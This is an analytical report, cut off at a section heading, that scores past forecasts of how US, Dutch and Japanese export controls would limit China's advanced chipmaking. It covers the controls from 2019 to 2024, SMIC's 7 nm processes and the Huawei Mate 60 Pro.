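# How forecasts of export control effectiveness against China have fared

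## Chip generations, the export controls and how a forecast is scored

Since 2019 the United States has tried to keep China from buying the most advanced computer chips and the machines that make them. The Netherlands and Japan, which build many of those machines, added their own rules in 2023. Officials, analysts, chip companies and forecasting platforms have predicted how long the restrictions would hold China back. They forecast whether and when Chinese factories would be able to make "7 nm" and "5 nm" chips, and when China would have AI chips to rival Nvidia's. Many of the dates they gave have passed, so one can now check the predictions against events.

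People who propose to ration AI hardware, or to build locks into it, assume that a state cut off from foreign chips cannot quickly make its own. Their plans therefore depend on the state's rebuild time, the years it would need to make adequate replacements at home. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites estimates that the most ambitious on-chip controls would take five and a half to eight years to develop and roll out, about as long as chipmaking may stay concentrated enough for them to work.

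### From design to accelerator

Engineers at a firm such as Nvidia, or Huawei's subsidiary HiSilicon, lay out a chip's circuit with specialised software and send the layout to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for others. TSMC in Taiwan is the world's largest foundry, and SMIC in Shanghai is the most advanced in China.

The foundry works on wafers, discs of silicon usually 300 mm across. *Introduction to AI chip making in China* (Grunewald and Phenicie, 2023) describes how machines build chips on the wafer. They coat it with a light-sensitive chemical, shine ultraviolet light on it through a patterned mask (lithography), wash away part of the coating, and etch the material that the coating no longer protects. Then they lay down the next layer and begin again. The process takes hundreds of steps, building the transistors first and then the metal wiring on top. The finished wafer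 goes to another plant, which cuts it into dies, tests them and seals the good ones in packages.

An AI accelerator, a chip built to train or run AI models, usually combines a processor with stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which feed it data, in one package. So a country can make plenty of processor dies and still be short of accelerators if it lacks the memory.

### What "7 nm" refers to

Chip generations are labelled by "node", such as 7 nm. The number once tracked the size of the transistors, but it no longer does, and a 7 nm chip need not have any part that measures seven nanometres. Grunewald and Phenicie suggest reading the node as a generation, like 4G and 5G in mobile phones. A smaller number means more transistors in the same area, and usually a chip that is faster or uses less power.

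Chipmakers choose their own names for process generations, which makes forecasts harder to score. SMIC calls the processes that followed its 14 nm process N+1, N+2 and N+3. N+2 is generally considered a 7 nm-class process, but N+3 is harder to classify. Tom's Hardware's *SMIC's third-gen 7nm node shows smaller metal pitch than Intel 18A* puts its density at about 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre, a little above the 107.7 million of N6, TSMC's late refinement of its own 7 nm process. The research firm SemiAnalysis, which took the chips apart, also found N+3 and N6 comparable in density, but judged N+3 behind on cost and maturity. The Huawei phone processor it examined performs about as well as those in the best Android phones of three years earlier. Whether a process like N+3 counts as a "5 nm" success depends on what the forecaster meant by 5 nm, and many forecasters never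 specified.

### Making fine patterns with coarse light

Deep-ultraviolet (DUV) lithography machines for advanced chips use light with a wavelength of 193 nm. They are called "immersion DUV" machines because they put a film of water between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the image. Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines use light with a wavelength of 13.5 nm. Only the Dutch firm ASML makes EUV machines, and developing them took ASML and its partners about three decades and billions of dollars.

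According to ASML's *Light and lasers*, 193 nm light can print features as small as 38 nm. Lines of that width with equal gaps between them have a pitch, or repeat distance, of 76 nm. The tightest wiring in TSMC's 7 nm process has a pitch of about 40 nm, so printing it with 193 nm light takes more than one exposure.

Multipatterning gets around the limit. In its simplest form, the foundry splits a dense pattern between two masks and prints the second half in the gaps left by the first, which works only if the second exposure lands within a few nanometres of the right place. The self-aligned version reduces that risk. Machines print a line, coat its sides with a thin film and then remove the line, leaving two thin walls. Repeating the process turns the two walls into four, which reduces a pitch of 76 nm to 19 nm. SemiWiki, a semiconductor industry site, gives a similar figure of about 20 nm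 for quadruple patterning with immersion machines. Its analysis describes 5 nm and even 3 nm chips as theoretically possible this way, but with "spiraling costs" and ever tighter limits on what designers may draw.

EUV does the same job in fewer steps, which reduces alignment errors, as IEEE's *Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* explains. This makes production cheaper, faster and more reliable, but 7 nm chips can be made without it. *China's SMIC Plays 7 nm Card*, by the chip-analysis firm TechInsights, points out that TSMC and Intel both made 7 nm products without EUV, and TSMC was doing so in volume by 2018, before any of the forecasts that follow. Products already on sale therefore contradicted any forecast that assumed 7 nm required EUV.

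The main disagreement is over cost. Grunewald and Phenicie argue that a foundry needs EUV to go below 5 nm, and to compete economically at 5 nm. TechInsights replies, in effect, that a state that wants the chips for national security may not care about competing economically. Harjani, writing for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, makes much the same point but doubts that the approach stays practical at 3 nm. Even with subsidies, a foundry with a fixed stock of lithography machines finishes fewer wafers the more exposures each wafer needs, because every exposure takes machine time.

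### Why large dies suffer most

Yield is the share of dies on a wafer that work. If fatal defects fall at random, a standard approximation is

yield = e^(−A × D)

where A is the area of the die in square centimetres and D is the number of fatal defects per square centimetre.

At a defect density (D) of 0.2 per cm², a 1 cm² phone chip would yield 82% and an 8 cm² AI die, which is close to the largest that lithography machines can print, would yield 20%. A 300 mm wafer has room for roughly 700 phone chips or 88 AI dies, ignoring waste at the edge, so the foundry would get about 570 good phone chips or 18 good AI dies. With a worse process, where D is 0.5, the phone chip would still yield 61%, but the AI die would yield under 2%, or one or two per wafer.

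These numbers are invented, and real designers can reduce the losses from defects. They include spare processor cores and switch off the faulty ones, or they build the processor from several smaller dies, which yield better, as Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) note in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*. Even so, a foundry can be able to supply chips for phones and nearly unable to supply them for data centres, on the same process in the same month, so a phone on sale is weak evidence about the supply of AI chips.

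### The controls, 2019 to 2024

Some of the rules stop China from buying finished chips, others from buying the means to make them. The main ones, in order:

- 30 June 2019, EUV. ASML's Dutch licence to ship an EUV machine to a Chinese customer, reportedly SMIC, expired unused, and the Dutch government did not renew it. Reuters' *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale* describes the lobbying behind this. Washington could not block the sale itself, because American parts made up less than 25% of the machine's value.
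- 15 May 2020, Huawei's foundries. The US had put Huawei on its Entity List, a register of firms that exporters need a licence to supply, in May 2019, but foreign foundries went on making Huawei's own designs. U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Addresses Huawei's Efforts to Undermine Entity List* announced a rule that extended the licence requirement to foundries abroad that used American equipment. TSMC took no new Huawei orders from that day and planned to ship nothing after 14 September, according to Caixin's *TSMC Cuts Off Computer Chip Sales to Huawei Under U.S. Sanctions* (2020). In August the US widened the rule to chips that other firms had designed.
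- December 2020, SMIC. The US put SMIC on the Entity List too, with a presumption of denial for items "uniquely required" to make chips at 10 nm and below.
- 7 October 2022, China as a whole. Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) restricted AI chips above a performance threshold, and also equipment for any Chinese factory making advanced logic chips at 16 or 14 nm or below. American citizens and residents now needed a licence to help such factories.
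- 23 July 2023, Japan. Licensing began for 23 items, a count reported in Caixin's *Japan Chip Export Curbs to Take Effect in July* (2023). The rules apply to every destination and do not single out China, as CSIS's *Updated Japanese Export Controls on High-Performance Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* makes clear.
- 1 September 2023, the Netherlands. Government of the Netherlands' *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2023) introduced licensing, again for all destinations, that reached some immersion DUV machines. The Dutch brought in more types a year later, as set out in Government of the Netherlands' *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2024).
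- 17 October 2023, the US revision. Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) tightened the chip threshold, covered more equipment, and extended the chip rules to foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies.
- 2 December 2024, equipment and memory. Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China's Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024) added 24 types of equipment, high-bandwidth memory and 140 Entity List entries.

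According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, the chip threshold applies to the trillions of multiply-and-add operations a chip can do each second, doubled because each counts as two operations, and multiplied by the number of bits in the values it handles. Nvidia's A100 does 156 trillion at 16 bits, which gives 2 × 156 × 16 = 4,992, just over the 2022 limit of 4,800. But the 2022 rule applied only to chips that also exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia therefore slowed that link, left the processor nearly unchanged, and sold the modified chips in China as the A800 and H800 until the 2023 revision dropped the data-link test. In December 2025 the US partly reversed its policy and approved sales of the more powerful H200 to vetted customers, for a 25% fee.

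The equipment rules also had gaps, and they began to restrict sales later than their announcement dates suggest. SMIC's listing singled out equipment "uniquely required" for chips at 10 nm and below. *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel*, from the Washington think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), explains that almost no machine fits that description. Industry sources told CSIS that foundries sometimes reuse more than 90% of their equipment between those nodes and older ones. Suppliers pointed this out in their licence applications, and between November 2020 and April 2021 the Commerce Department approved 188 licences worth nearly $42 billion for sales to SMIC. It began routinely refusing licences for SMIC's most advanced plants only after August 2021. The Dutch and Japanese rules came most of a year after the US controls of October 2022. According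 to CSIS, SMIC could legally acquire everything it needed for 7 nm under the pre-2022 rules, but in 2021 it still lacked practice.

### Scoring a forecast

"China will make 7 nm chips by 2025" could refer to any of four milestones:

1. a working sample;
2. a product on sale, which outsiders can buy and take apart;
3. volume production;
4. output competitive with the world leader in cost, performance and quantity.

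Years can separate one milestone from the next, and the last one moves because the leader keeps improving. Company announcements make the milestones harder to tell apart. Samsung began mass production at 3 nm in 2022, a few months before TSMC, but TSMC was well ahead as a manufacturer, with a reported initial yield of 60–80% against Samsung's 10–20%. A fair score compares the outcome with the milestone the forecaster named or, if the wording is loose, the one the context best supports.

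The error is the predicted date minus the date China reached the milestone, in years, so it is positive if China arrived sooner than predicted. A forecast of 2028 for a milestone reached in 2023 has an error of +5, and a forecast of 2022 for one reached in 2025 has an error of −3. If a forecaster in 2020 predicted "at least ten years" and China reached the milestone in 2023, the error is +7 or more. If the predicted date has passed and China has still not reached the milestone by late 2026, the error is negative and gets larger each year. If the predicted date is still ahead and China has not reached the milestone, the forecast has no error yet. A forecast with no date, such as "China cannot do this", can turn out wrong, but its error can't be measured in years.

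Many forecasts were conditional, predicting that China would stall at a particular node if the allies denied it certain equipment. Such a forecast is tested only if governments adopt the policy, and the SMIC listing shows how easy it is to think a policy was adopted when it was not. SMIC's achievements with machines it bought under licence are no evidence against a prediction about what it would do without them. Forecasters who predicted unconditionally that China would not have the chip by a certain year were also assuming that officials would write tight rules and enforce them. If their prediction failed because the rules had gaps or went unenforced, they were still wrong.

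Finally, scoring a forecast requires knowing who made the chip. Huawei stockpiled heavily before the 2020 cut-off, and other foreign chips reached China through legal sales or smuggling. In October 2024, Fortune's *TSMC cuts off customer secretly funneling chips to Huawei* (2024) reported that TechInsights had found a TSMC-made processor inside Huawei's latest AI chip. Huawei answered that it had produced nothing through TSMC since the US changed its rules. A TSMC-made die counts towards the computing power China has but not towards what China can make, even if the package carries a Huawei label.

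A die that SMIC made counts as Chinese-made, although SMIC relied heavily on foreign machines to make it. In 2023 industry experts told CSIS that Chinese toolmakers together could not supply even 10% of the types of advanced equipment a 7 nm plant needs. A forecast that China would make such chips on a production line without foreign equipment is a separate claim that is much harder to fulfil, and a SMIC chip made on imported machines does not fulfil it.

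## The 2019–2020 forecasts that denying equipment would end advanced chipmaking in China

Two of the earliest forecasts were also the most drastic. In *Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States* (Khan, 2019), Saif Khan of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) predicted that without foreign equipment China would eventually be able to make chips at 90 nm "at best". The world's leading chipmakers had reached 90 nm in 2003. China's SMIC had just introduced 14 nm, so a return to 90 nm would have set Chinese chipmaking back five generations.

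Four months later, Khan and Flynn (2020) published *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips* with the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. They estimated that if the United States, Japan and the Netherlands stopped selling China the equipment for chips at 45 nm and below, Chinese firms' share of world chipmaking capacity would fall from 15.2% to 10.6%. Weighted for how advanced the chips are, it would fall from 3.0% to 0.2%. They also predicted, more modestly, that the existing Dutch refusal to license EUV machines would by itself keep Chinese factories from getting past 7 nm "for the foreseeable future".

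Neither paper gives dates for its forecasts, so we can't measure how many years off they were. We can still examine whether governments did what the forecasts required and whether the reasoning was sound.

### Why 90 nm

The argument starts from how few companies make the machines. In Khan's figures, firms from the United States, Japan and the Netherlands held more than 90% of the equipment market, and six companies held 78%. Only ASML and Japan's Nikon sold immersion DUV machines. American and Japanese firms dominated the tools for deposition (laying down thin films), etching and process control (checking the wafer for errors between steps). The three governments together could therefore cut China off. This part of the argument has held up, as ASML alone now has about 99% of the market for immersion machines.

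China also could not replace the foreign equipment with its own. Khan and Flynn estimated that Chinese firms made about 2% of the world's chipmaking equipment, and only a few of the dozens of types that a factory needs. The forecast of "90 nm at best" followed from this premise and rested on one company's best product, a 90 nm lithography machine that SMEE in Shanghai was developing. Khan took that machine as the ceiling while doubting that it would work reliably at scale.

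Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market for equipment rose from 6% in 2020 to 14% in 2023, mainly outside lithography, according to *Selling the Forges of the Future*, a 2025 investigation by the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party based on sales data from the five largest foreign toolmakers. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* gives some reason to doubt a standard objection to Khan's proposal, that denying tools would only push China to make its own, since Chinese toolmakers progressed most in the types of equipment that nobody had restricted. But those tools may also be easier to copy, which would produce the same pattern.

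Khan thought China could not catch up quickly because it lacked tacit know-how, the knowledge that engineers gain only by doing the work. Khan considered this a tighter constraint than access to money, blueprints or machines to take apart. China had recruited perhaps a thousand engineers from Taiwan's chip factories, but Taiwan has no large toolmaking industry. The people who know how to build the machines are mostly American, Japanese and Dutch, and Khan and Flynn pointed out that export controls would make it illegal for them to help. Khan admitted in an endnote that it was unclear how long China would need to acquire the know-how if it really tried, an estimate that a dated forecast would have needed.

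These premises imply only that China would stop adding advanced capacity. To predict a decline in that capacity, Khan and Flynn also had to argue that the imported machines would wear out. They reasoned that toolmakers normally service the machines they sell, that the same controls could forbid this, and that Chinese factories would be unable to keep the machines running on their own.

The evidence for this last step was weak. Khan and Flynn took the large trade in refurbished machines as a sign that repair is hard, but it is at least as good a sign that people with the right skills and parts can keep old machines running for a long time. They also cited Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese chipmaker that the US put under strict controls in 2018. American and Dutch suppliers withdrew their support staff, and the company halted work at its new $6 billion factory. But Jinhua was still installing its equipment,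 while SMIC had been running factories for well over a decade, so the case is weak evidence of how long SMIC could last without help.

### What the fall to 0.2% measures

The "quality-adjusted" share counts transistors made per month, while the ordinary share counts wafers. Each new node roughly doubles the number of transistors that fit in a given area. The 16/14 nm generation is five nodes after 90 nm, so a wafer at 14 nm counts for about 2⁵ = 32 wafers at 90 nm.

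Khan and Flynn took a 2019 industry list of the world's chip factories and, in effect, removed all Chinese-owned capacity at 45 nm and below. With world capacity held constant, that removes about 30% of China's wafers and 93% of its transistors. They did not model how fast the machines would wear out, so the 0.2% shows how much China would lose if the wear-out argument were completely right, but it is not evidence for that argument.

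The starting figure of 3.0% was probably too high as well. For lack of better data, Khan and Flynn treated each factory as if it made only the smallest transistors it could make or planned to make, a limitation they acknowledged. *The Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Khan, Mann and Peterson, 2021) put SMIC's 14 nm capacity at 6,000 wafers a month, far below the planned 35,000.

These totals also exclude foreign-owned factories in China, such as those of TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix. Counting by location, Khan and Flynn found that China had 6.1% of quality-adjusted capacity and would keep 3.3% if the allies cut off Chinese firms but not foreign ones.

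### What China bought as the rules tightened

Chinese chipmakers were buying large amounts of manufacturing equipment before most of the export controls existed. By late 2018, China was the second-largest importer of American chipmaking equipment, ahead of Taiwan, which had more factory capacity.

The SMIC listing of December 2020 did little to stop sales. Over the next four years, one toolmaker applied for 196 licences to supply SMIC and its affiliates, and the Commerce Department approved 110 and refused 22. It approved 39 of another toolmaker's 66 applications and refused five. The remaining applications were pending or had been returned without a decision. The House committee thinks these licences were very likely for less advanced equipment. That partly defends the licensing officers' decisions, but Khan and Flynn's scenario required the allies to withhold equipment for 45 nm and 28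 nm chips too.

After the American controls of October 2022, Chinese customers increased their spending with the five toolmakers, which reached $38 billion in 2024, 66% more than in 2022. But the three American firms' sales to companies already on a US restricted list fell by 56% over the same period, to $786 million. ASML and Tokyo Electron, which most of the American rules did not bind, sold those companies about $4.2 billion of equipment in 2024.

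Some American sales also seem to have moved to new customers. Between 2023 and 2024, Lam Research, a US maker of etching and deposition tools, sold about $900 million less to Chinese companies already on a US list and about $2 billion more to Chinese companies not yet on one.

DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology publication, found in Chinese customs data that imports of Japanese equipment in 2023 grew fastest in July, when Japan's licensing began, and in December. The July increase looks like a rush to beat the deadline. The December increase came five months after it, so Japanese suppliers must have kept shipping equipment that was either licensed or not on the control list.

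Chinese buyers responded most clearly to the Dutch rules. The average price of a piece of equipment from the Netherlands rose from about $14 million in 2022 to nearly $30 million in 2023, which DIGITIMES attributes to purchases of better DUV machines. The Edge Singapore described Chinese buyers as rushing to stockpile these machines before the restrictions took hold in January 2024. The Dutch government cut the stockpiling slightly short by withdrawing part of a licence for 2023 shipments of two advanced immersion models, the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i, according to ASML's *Statement regarding partial revocation export license* (2024).

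Chinese orders for those two models then fell to zero. Orders for the NXT:1980i, an older immersion machine that can also make 7 nm chips, nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024. China bought 26% of the immersion machines ASML sold in 2022, 45% in 2023 and 70% in 2024.

In September 2024 the Dutch extended their licensing to the 1980i, as Wccftech's *ASML Will Now Require Dutch License To Ship Older Chip Machines* (2024) reported. China's share of ASML's sales then fell from 36% in 2024 to 24% in the first quarter of 2025. Total equipment spending in China was $49.3 billion in 2025, only half a percent less than the year before and more than in any other region, according to the industry association SEMI (2026).

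ASML gave investors another explanation for the surge, which TechPowerUp quotes. Chinese customers had received far fewer machines than they ordered in the previous two years, and ASML filled that backlog when other customers postponed deliveries in 2023. This probably accounts for part of the rise in 2023, but it is less convincing for 2024, when China's share went much higher. The reason for the surge hardly matters for judging the forecasts, since the machines reached China either way.

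### Why the 90 nm forecast is untested

Khan's forecast depended on three governments blocking sales, but they mostly allowed sales to continue. The American rules of 2022 allowed 28 nm and 40 nm production to expand. The Dutch rules blocked the newest immersion machines but allowed most buyers to get the 1980i. In November 2023, ASML's China president described the coming restrictions, which covered products that made up only 10–15% of the company's Chinese sales that year, according to TMTPost's *ASML Has Installed 1,400 Lithography and Metrology Machines in China* (2023).

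*A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, counts about 180 DUV machines that China imported between 2021 and 2024, apparently all immersion machines. Under the policy Khan and Flynn proposed, the number would have been close to zero.

So neither SMIC's progress to 7 nm nor China's small share of advanced production shows whether the 90 nm forecast was right. The House committee found that China's capacity at advanced logic nodes had grown only a little since 2020, while its share of older chips kept rising. That fits the view that partial denial slows expansion, but Khan and Flynn made the much stronger prediction that full denial would make capacity shrink.

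The closest thing to a test of the wear-out argument is the American restriction on servicing. Since October 2022, Americans have needed a licence to maintain equipment in China's advanced factories, and those factories have not closed. But ASML has continued to service machines in China and has a repair centre in Beijing, so the factories' survival shows at most that advanced production can continue for a few years without most American engineers.

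The MATCH Act, a bill in the US Congress, may still provide a proper test, since it would cut off China's access to the 1980i. But it would follow years of heavy buying that have left China with far more machines than in 2019. ASML alone had installed about 1,400 lithography and measuring machines there by late 2023. Even if the wear-out argument is correct, the effect Khan expected "eventually" is now further away than when Khan wrote.

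It would be unfair to blame Khan for a policy that governments did not adopt. The 2019 paper warned that officials often granted licences for this equipment, and Khan and Flynn urged them to stop. But both papers left out the time between proposing a ban and enforcing it, and how much equipment a worried customer can buy in that time. Anyone who used the 90 nm figure to estimate what China could make in the 2020s would have been badly wrong.

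### The revision of January 2021

Khan became more cautious within a year. In *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, Khan (2021) still wanted the three governments to refuse licences, but now expected China's advanced capacity to "freeze in place or even shrink". Khan called it "more speculative" that imported machines would break down without repairs, and said this might take years. Khan now thought China might fail to maintain capacity at 14 nm or perhaps 28 nm, whereas Khan and Flynn had expected it to lose everything at 45 nm and below.

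In 2020 Khan and Flynn suggested that subsidies explained why China imported more American equipment than Taiwan did, but in 2021 Khan cited the same imports as clear evidence that Chinese factories were stockpiling. Khan also noticed the gap in the "uniquely required" wording of the SMIC listing when the listing was a month old.

The paper compares four possible cut-offs for an equipment ban:

| Ban on equipment for chips at | Cost of the best chips China could still make, compared with 5 nm chips | Khan's rating |
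|---|---|---|
| 45 nm and below | 25 times | Moderately effective in the near term |
| 28 nm and below | 13 times | Highly effective in at least the near term |
| 16 nm and below | 5 times | Highly effective in the medium or long term |
| 5 nm and below | Less than 2 times | Highly effective in the long term, but perhaps too limited |

The 45 nm cut-off, which Khan and Flynn had used for their headline numbers, now had the lowest rating. SMIC already owned many immersion machines for 40 nm production, so a ban would have little effect on its output at that level. Khan now thought a cut-off at 28 nm or 16 nm would hold up better. The US chose 16/14 nm for its 2022 rules.

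Khan supported strict denial with a historical precedent. In 1986 the CIA estimated that the Soviet Union, then eight or nine years behind in chips, would have been another decade behind without Western technology and would have made at least 90% fewer large chips. But the Soviet Union did get the technology, including more than 3,000 pieces of Western chipmaking equipment, so the CIA's estimate is itself an untested conditional forecast and weaker support for denial than it appears.

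### The EUV ceiling

The prediction about EUV remained as strong as before. Khan wrote in 2021 that the Dutch decision limited China to 7 nm, and Khan, Mann and Peterson wrote that it "already prevents" anything more advanced.

Governments met the condition in this case, since no EUV machine has gone to China. In 2026 the AI Futures Project still gave 7 nm as China's most advanced node and reported that SMIC had not reached a viable yield at 5 nm. Khan and Flynn had described EUV as necessary to "mass-produce" the most advanced chips, so volume production is the fair milestone. By that measure, the forecast has held for more than six years. It has already failed if a product on sale is enough and SMIC's N+3 process is classed as 5 nm.

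Khan and Flynn also deserve credit for predicting that 7 nm would be the limit of what China could make with the machines it could still buy. SMIC did reach 7 nm. Their technical argument for that limit was too strong, though, since multipatterning can in principle go past 7 nm at a higher cost. China also bought some of ASML's better immersion machines before the Dutch restricted them, and the House committee considers those machines capable of 5 nm.

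In the 2021 paper, Khan predicted a "muted impact" from a ban that blocked China only from chips at 5 nm and below, because chips one generation older would cost less than twice as much. SMIC's cost penalty is probably larger, since it appears to make its 7 nm chips at low yields.

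## 7 nm: what was expected and what SMIC produced

The clearest dated predictions that China would make 7 nm-class chips came from SMIC. On an earnings call in early 2020, its co-chief executive, Liang Mong Song, described N+1, the process that would follow SMIC's 14 nm. CDRinfo's *China's SMIC Says Its N-1 Production Process Could Partially Compete* (2020) reproduces his comparison of N+1 with TSMC's and Samsung's 7 nm processes. He said N+1 would use 57% less power than 14 nm and shrink logic circuits by 63%, and on those measures he called it "very close to 7". But chips would run only 20% faster than at 14 nm, compared with a gain of about 35% for the 7 nm processes already on the market. SMIC planned limited production for the fourth quarter of 2020. Neither N+1 nor its successor, N+2, would need EUV, as TechPowerUp also reported at the time, though SMIC hoped to move a few layers of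 N+2 to EUV later.

In *SMIC Details Its N+1 Process Technology*, Shilov (2020) wrote that high-volume production should follow in 2021 or 2022 if trial runs began in late 2020. Shilov also expected N+2 to use EUV, in which case SMIC could not have produced it once the Dutch refused the EUV export licence.

In December 2020 Liang offered to resign, upset that SMIC was bringing in a former superior from TSMC as vice chairman. Zafar printed a translation of the resignation letter in *SMIC & Chinese Pursuit of Latest 5nm Chip Process Will Be Gutted*. Liang wrote that N+1 was in mass production, that development of "7 nm" was complete, and that risk production (trial runs before mass production) would start in April 2021. Since Liang listed N+1 separately, "7 nm" probably meant N+2. Zafar predicted that without Liang, China would find it extremely hard, if not impossible, to get around the sanctions.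 SMIC kept Liang with extra perks, according to Caixin Global (2021), so that prediction went untested.

Hardly anyone outside SMIC named a year for 7 nm production. Khan and Flynn had treated 7 nm as the most advanced node China could reach without EUV, but gave no date. In June 2020 the Chinese broker Guolian Securities reported that SMIC planned to make 35,000 wafers a month at 7 nm at its most advanced Shanghai plant, but it gave no date either.

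SMIC had a working sample on time. In October 2020 the Chinese design firm Innosilicon announced that it had completed and tested a chip on N+1, and by December Gizmochina (2020) was reporting small-scale trial production. But SMIC's annual report for 2020 mentions only a "second-generation FinFET" process in risk production (FinFETs are the fin-shaped transistors SMIC uses at 14 nm and below). Wccftech's *SMIC Bought Disgruntled Chief $3 Million Housing Unit Before His Protest* points out that the term 7 nm was missing. If the second generation was N+1, as seems likely, Liang had been exaggerating about mass production.

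### A chip in a bitcoin miner

In July 2022 TechInsights reported that it had found a SMIC chip with 7 nm features inside the MinerVa, a machine for mining bitcoin. The last SMIC process the firm had seen was 14 nm. In *SMIC's Next Generation Process*, Abt answered questions about the find for TechInsights, explaining that a teardown reveals a chip's structures, materials and dimensions, but not which machines made it. Abt expected SMIC's production capability to be "very limited", but inferred this from the complexity of making 7 nm chips without EUV, since one chip can't show how many others exist.

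A mining chip is also simpler to manufacture than a phone processor because it lacks the dense on-chip memory, according to CSIS. CSIS reports that SMIC was selling these N+1 chips by July 2022 and perhaps as early as July 2021. China therefore reached the "product on sale" milestone in 2021 or 2022, about when Shilov had expected high-volume production. High-volume production came later and on a different process, N+2, so Shilov was one to two years too optimistic about SMIC.

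Three months after the TechInsights report, the US set the threshold for its new equipment controls at 16 and 14 nm. CSIS describes the goal as forcing Chinese chipmakers to shut down their advanced production lines or convert them to older technology. *Export Controls Are Only a Short-Term Solution to China's Chip Progress* (Hogan, 2023) called a freeze at 14 nm unrealistic because SMIC had passed that point before the rules existed. According to TechInsights, SMIC had gone from 14 nm to 7 nm in two years, faster than TSMC or Samsung.

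The threshold was a policy rather than a forecast, but it made sense only if officials expected SMIC to need new American machines, parts and advice to keep a 7 nm line running or improve it. They had some grounds for this. YMTC, China's leading maker of flash memory, had to drop plans, at least temporarily, for its most advanced product after the controls. But YMTC faced a blanket ban from December 2022, while SMIC already had a large stock of machines and could keep buying from Dutch, Japanese and South Korean suppliers.

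### The Mate 60 Pro

Huawei put the Mate 60 Pro on sale with almost no announcement on 29 August 2023, while US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo was visiting China. TechInsights took the phone apart and confirmed that SMIC had made its processor, the Kirin 9000S, on N+2, a second-generation 7 nm process. SMIC had been developing N+2 since at least early 2020, so much of the work came before the October 2022 controls.

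The Kirin 9000S was harder to make than the bitcoin miner's chip. It combined the main processor and a 5G modem on one die, which Apple did not do at the time. *China AI & Semiconductors Rise* (Patel, Ahmad and Xie of SemiAnalysis, 2023) rates its performance and power use as equal to those of Qualcomm phone chips that were one to two years old.

Patel and colleagues' best evidence about SMIC's N+2 process came from the A510, a small low-power core in the Kirin 9000S. A phone processor's speed depends on both its design and its manufacturing process, and the two effects are hard to separate from the outside. But the British firm Arm designs the A510 and licenses it to many companies. Qualcomm's leading chip of 2022 has the same core, and Samsung made that chip on 4LPX, nominally a 4 nm process. Comparing the two A510s therefore removes most of the difference in design. Patel and colleagues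 found them about equal in speed and power use, and concluded that N+2 was better than most people in the West realised.

4LPX was a weak process with poor yields, so matching it doesn't put N+2 level with TSMC. It does show that SMIC's transistors were good enough for a high-end phone, which a bitcoin miner could not have shown.

### "No evidence" of production at scale

After the teardown showed that SMIC could make 7 nm chips, the argument moved to how many it could make. On 19 September 2023 Raimondo said that the US had "no evidence" China could make them at scale. In CSIS's *Contextualizing the National Security Concerns over China's Domestically Produced High-End Chip*, Matthew Schleich and William Reinsch took this as confirming their doubts. They reasoned that multipatterning would tie up SMIC's machines and lower its yield, perhaps to 15%. They thought phones with the new chip might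 remain a small fraction of Huawei's range, and that production would probably be unprofitable and unsustainable in the long term.

Thea Kendler, the assistant secretary responsible for export controls, told a House panel later that year that "neither the performance nor yields" might match the market for the phone. She added that the chip performed worse than what Huawei had years before, according to Tom's Hardware's *US officials doubt China's SMIC foundry can produce enough 7nm chips*. That was correct, because TSMC had made the 2020 version for Huawei on its 5 nm process and it ran at higher clock speeds. A later Huawei phone chip, made on SMIC's N+3 process, is still well behind its global peers in energy efficiency, according to Lee (2026), *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap*.

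Hogan made the fullest case against mass production in December 2023, rating its likelihood as low. Huawei's phone had sold out almost immediately, which suggested a small stock. Analysts at the investment bank Jefferies thought SMIC could make only a "very small" volume, and that Huawei might be using old TSMC processors in some phones.

These are weak arguments. A phone can also sell out because many people want it. Schleich and Reinsch noted that Huawei had reportedly used up its stockpile of suitable processors by the third quarter of 2022. Hogan supported the stockpile theory by pointing out that some of the phones contained memory from SK Hynix, a South Korean firm that had stopped supplying Huawei, but a phone with old memory chips can still have a new processor.

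Better information was available that autumn. Industry sources told CSIS, for its longer study of the phone, that SMIC could process 35,000 FinFET wafers a month, that about a third of this capacity was making 7 nm chips, and that yield was roughly 50%. CSIS counts 550 Huawei processors to a wafer. A third of 35,000 is about 11,700, so output would be

11,700 × 550 × 0.5 ≈ 3.2 million processors a month,

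or about 39 million a year. At a yield of 15% it would be under 12 million. Huawei, meanwhile, expected to sell about 20 million phones with the new chip in 2023 and 60 million in 2024. Its plans fit the 50% figure much better, although reaching 60 million would still have needed about 18,000 wafers a month.

Patel and colleagues went further and forecast that SMIC could easily reach 30,000 7 nm wafers a month. They had heard that its first 7 nm plant would have 15 advanced immersion machines by the middle of 2024, with a few more quarters needed to bring them up to speed. They assumed 165 exposures an hour from each machine, half of what ASML claims for its latest model, and 60 exposures for each wafer. Over a 720-hour month that gives

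15 × 165 × 720 ÷ 60 ≈ 29,700 wafers.

This leaves no time for repairs, but the assumed speed is slow and only about 40 of the 60 layers need the best machines. The bigger uncertainty is the count of 15 machines, which came from unnamed sources.

### How many Kirin chips Huawei has shipped

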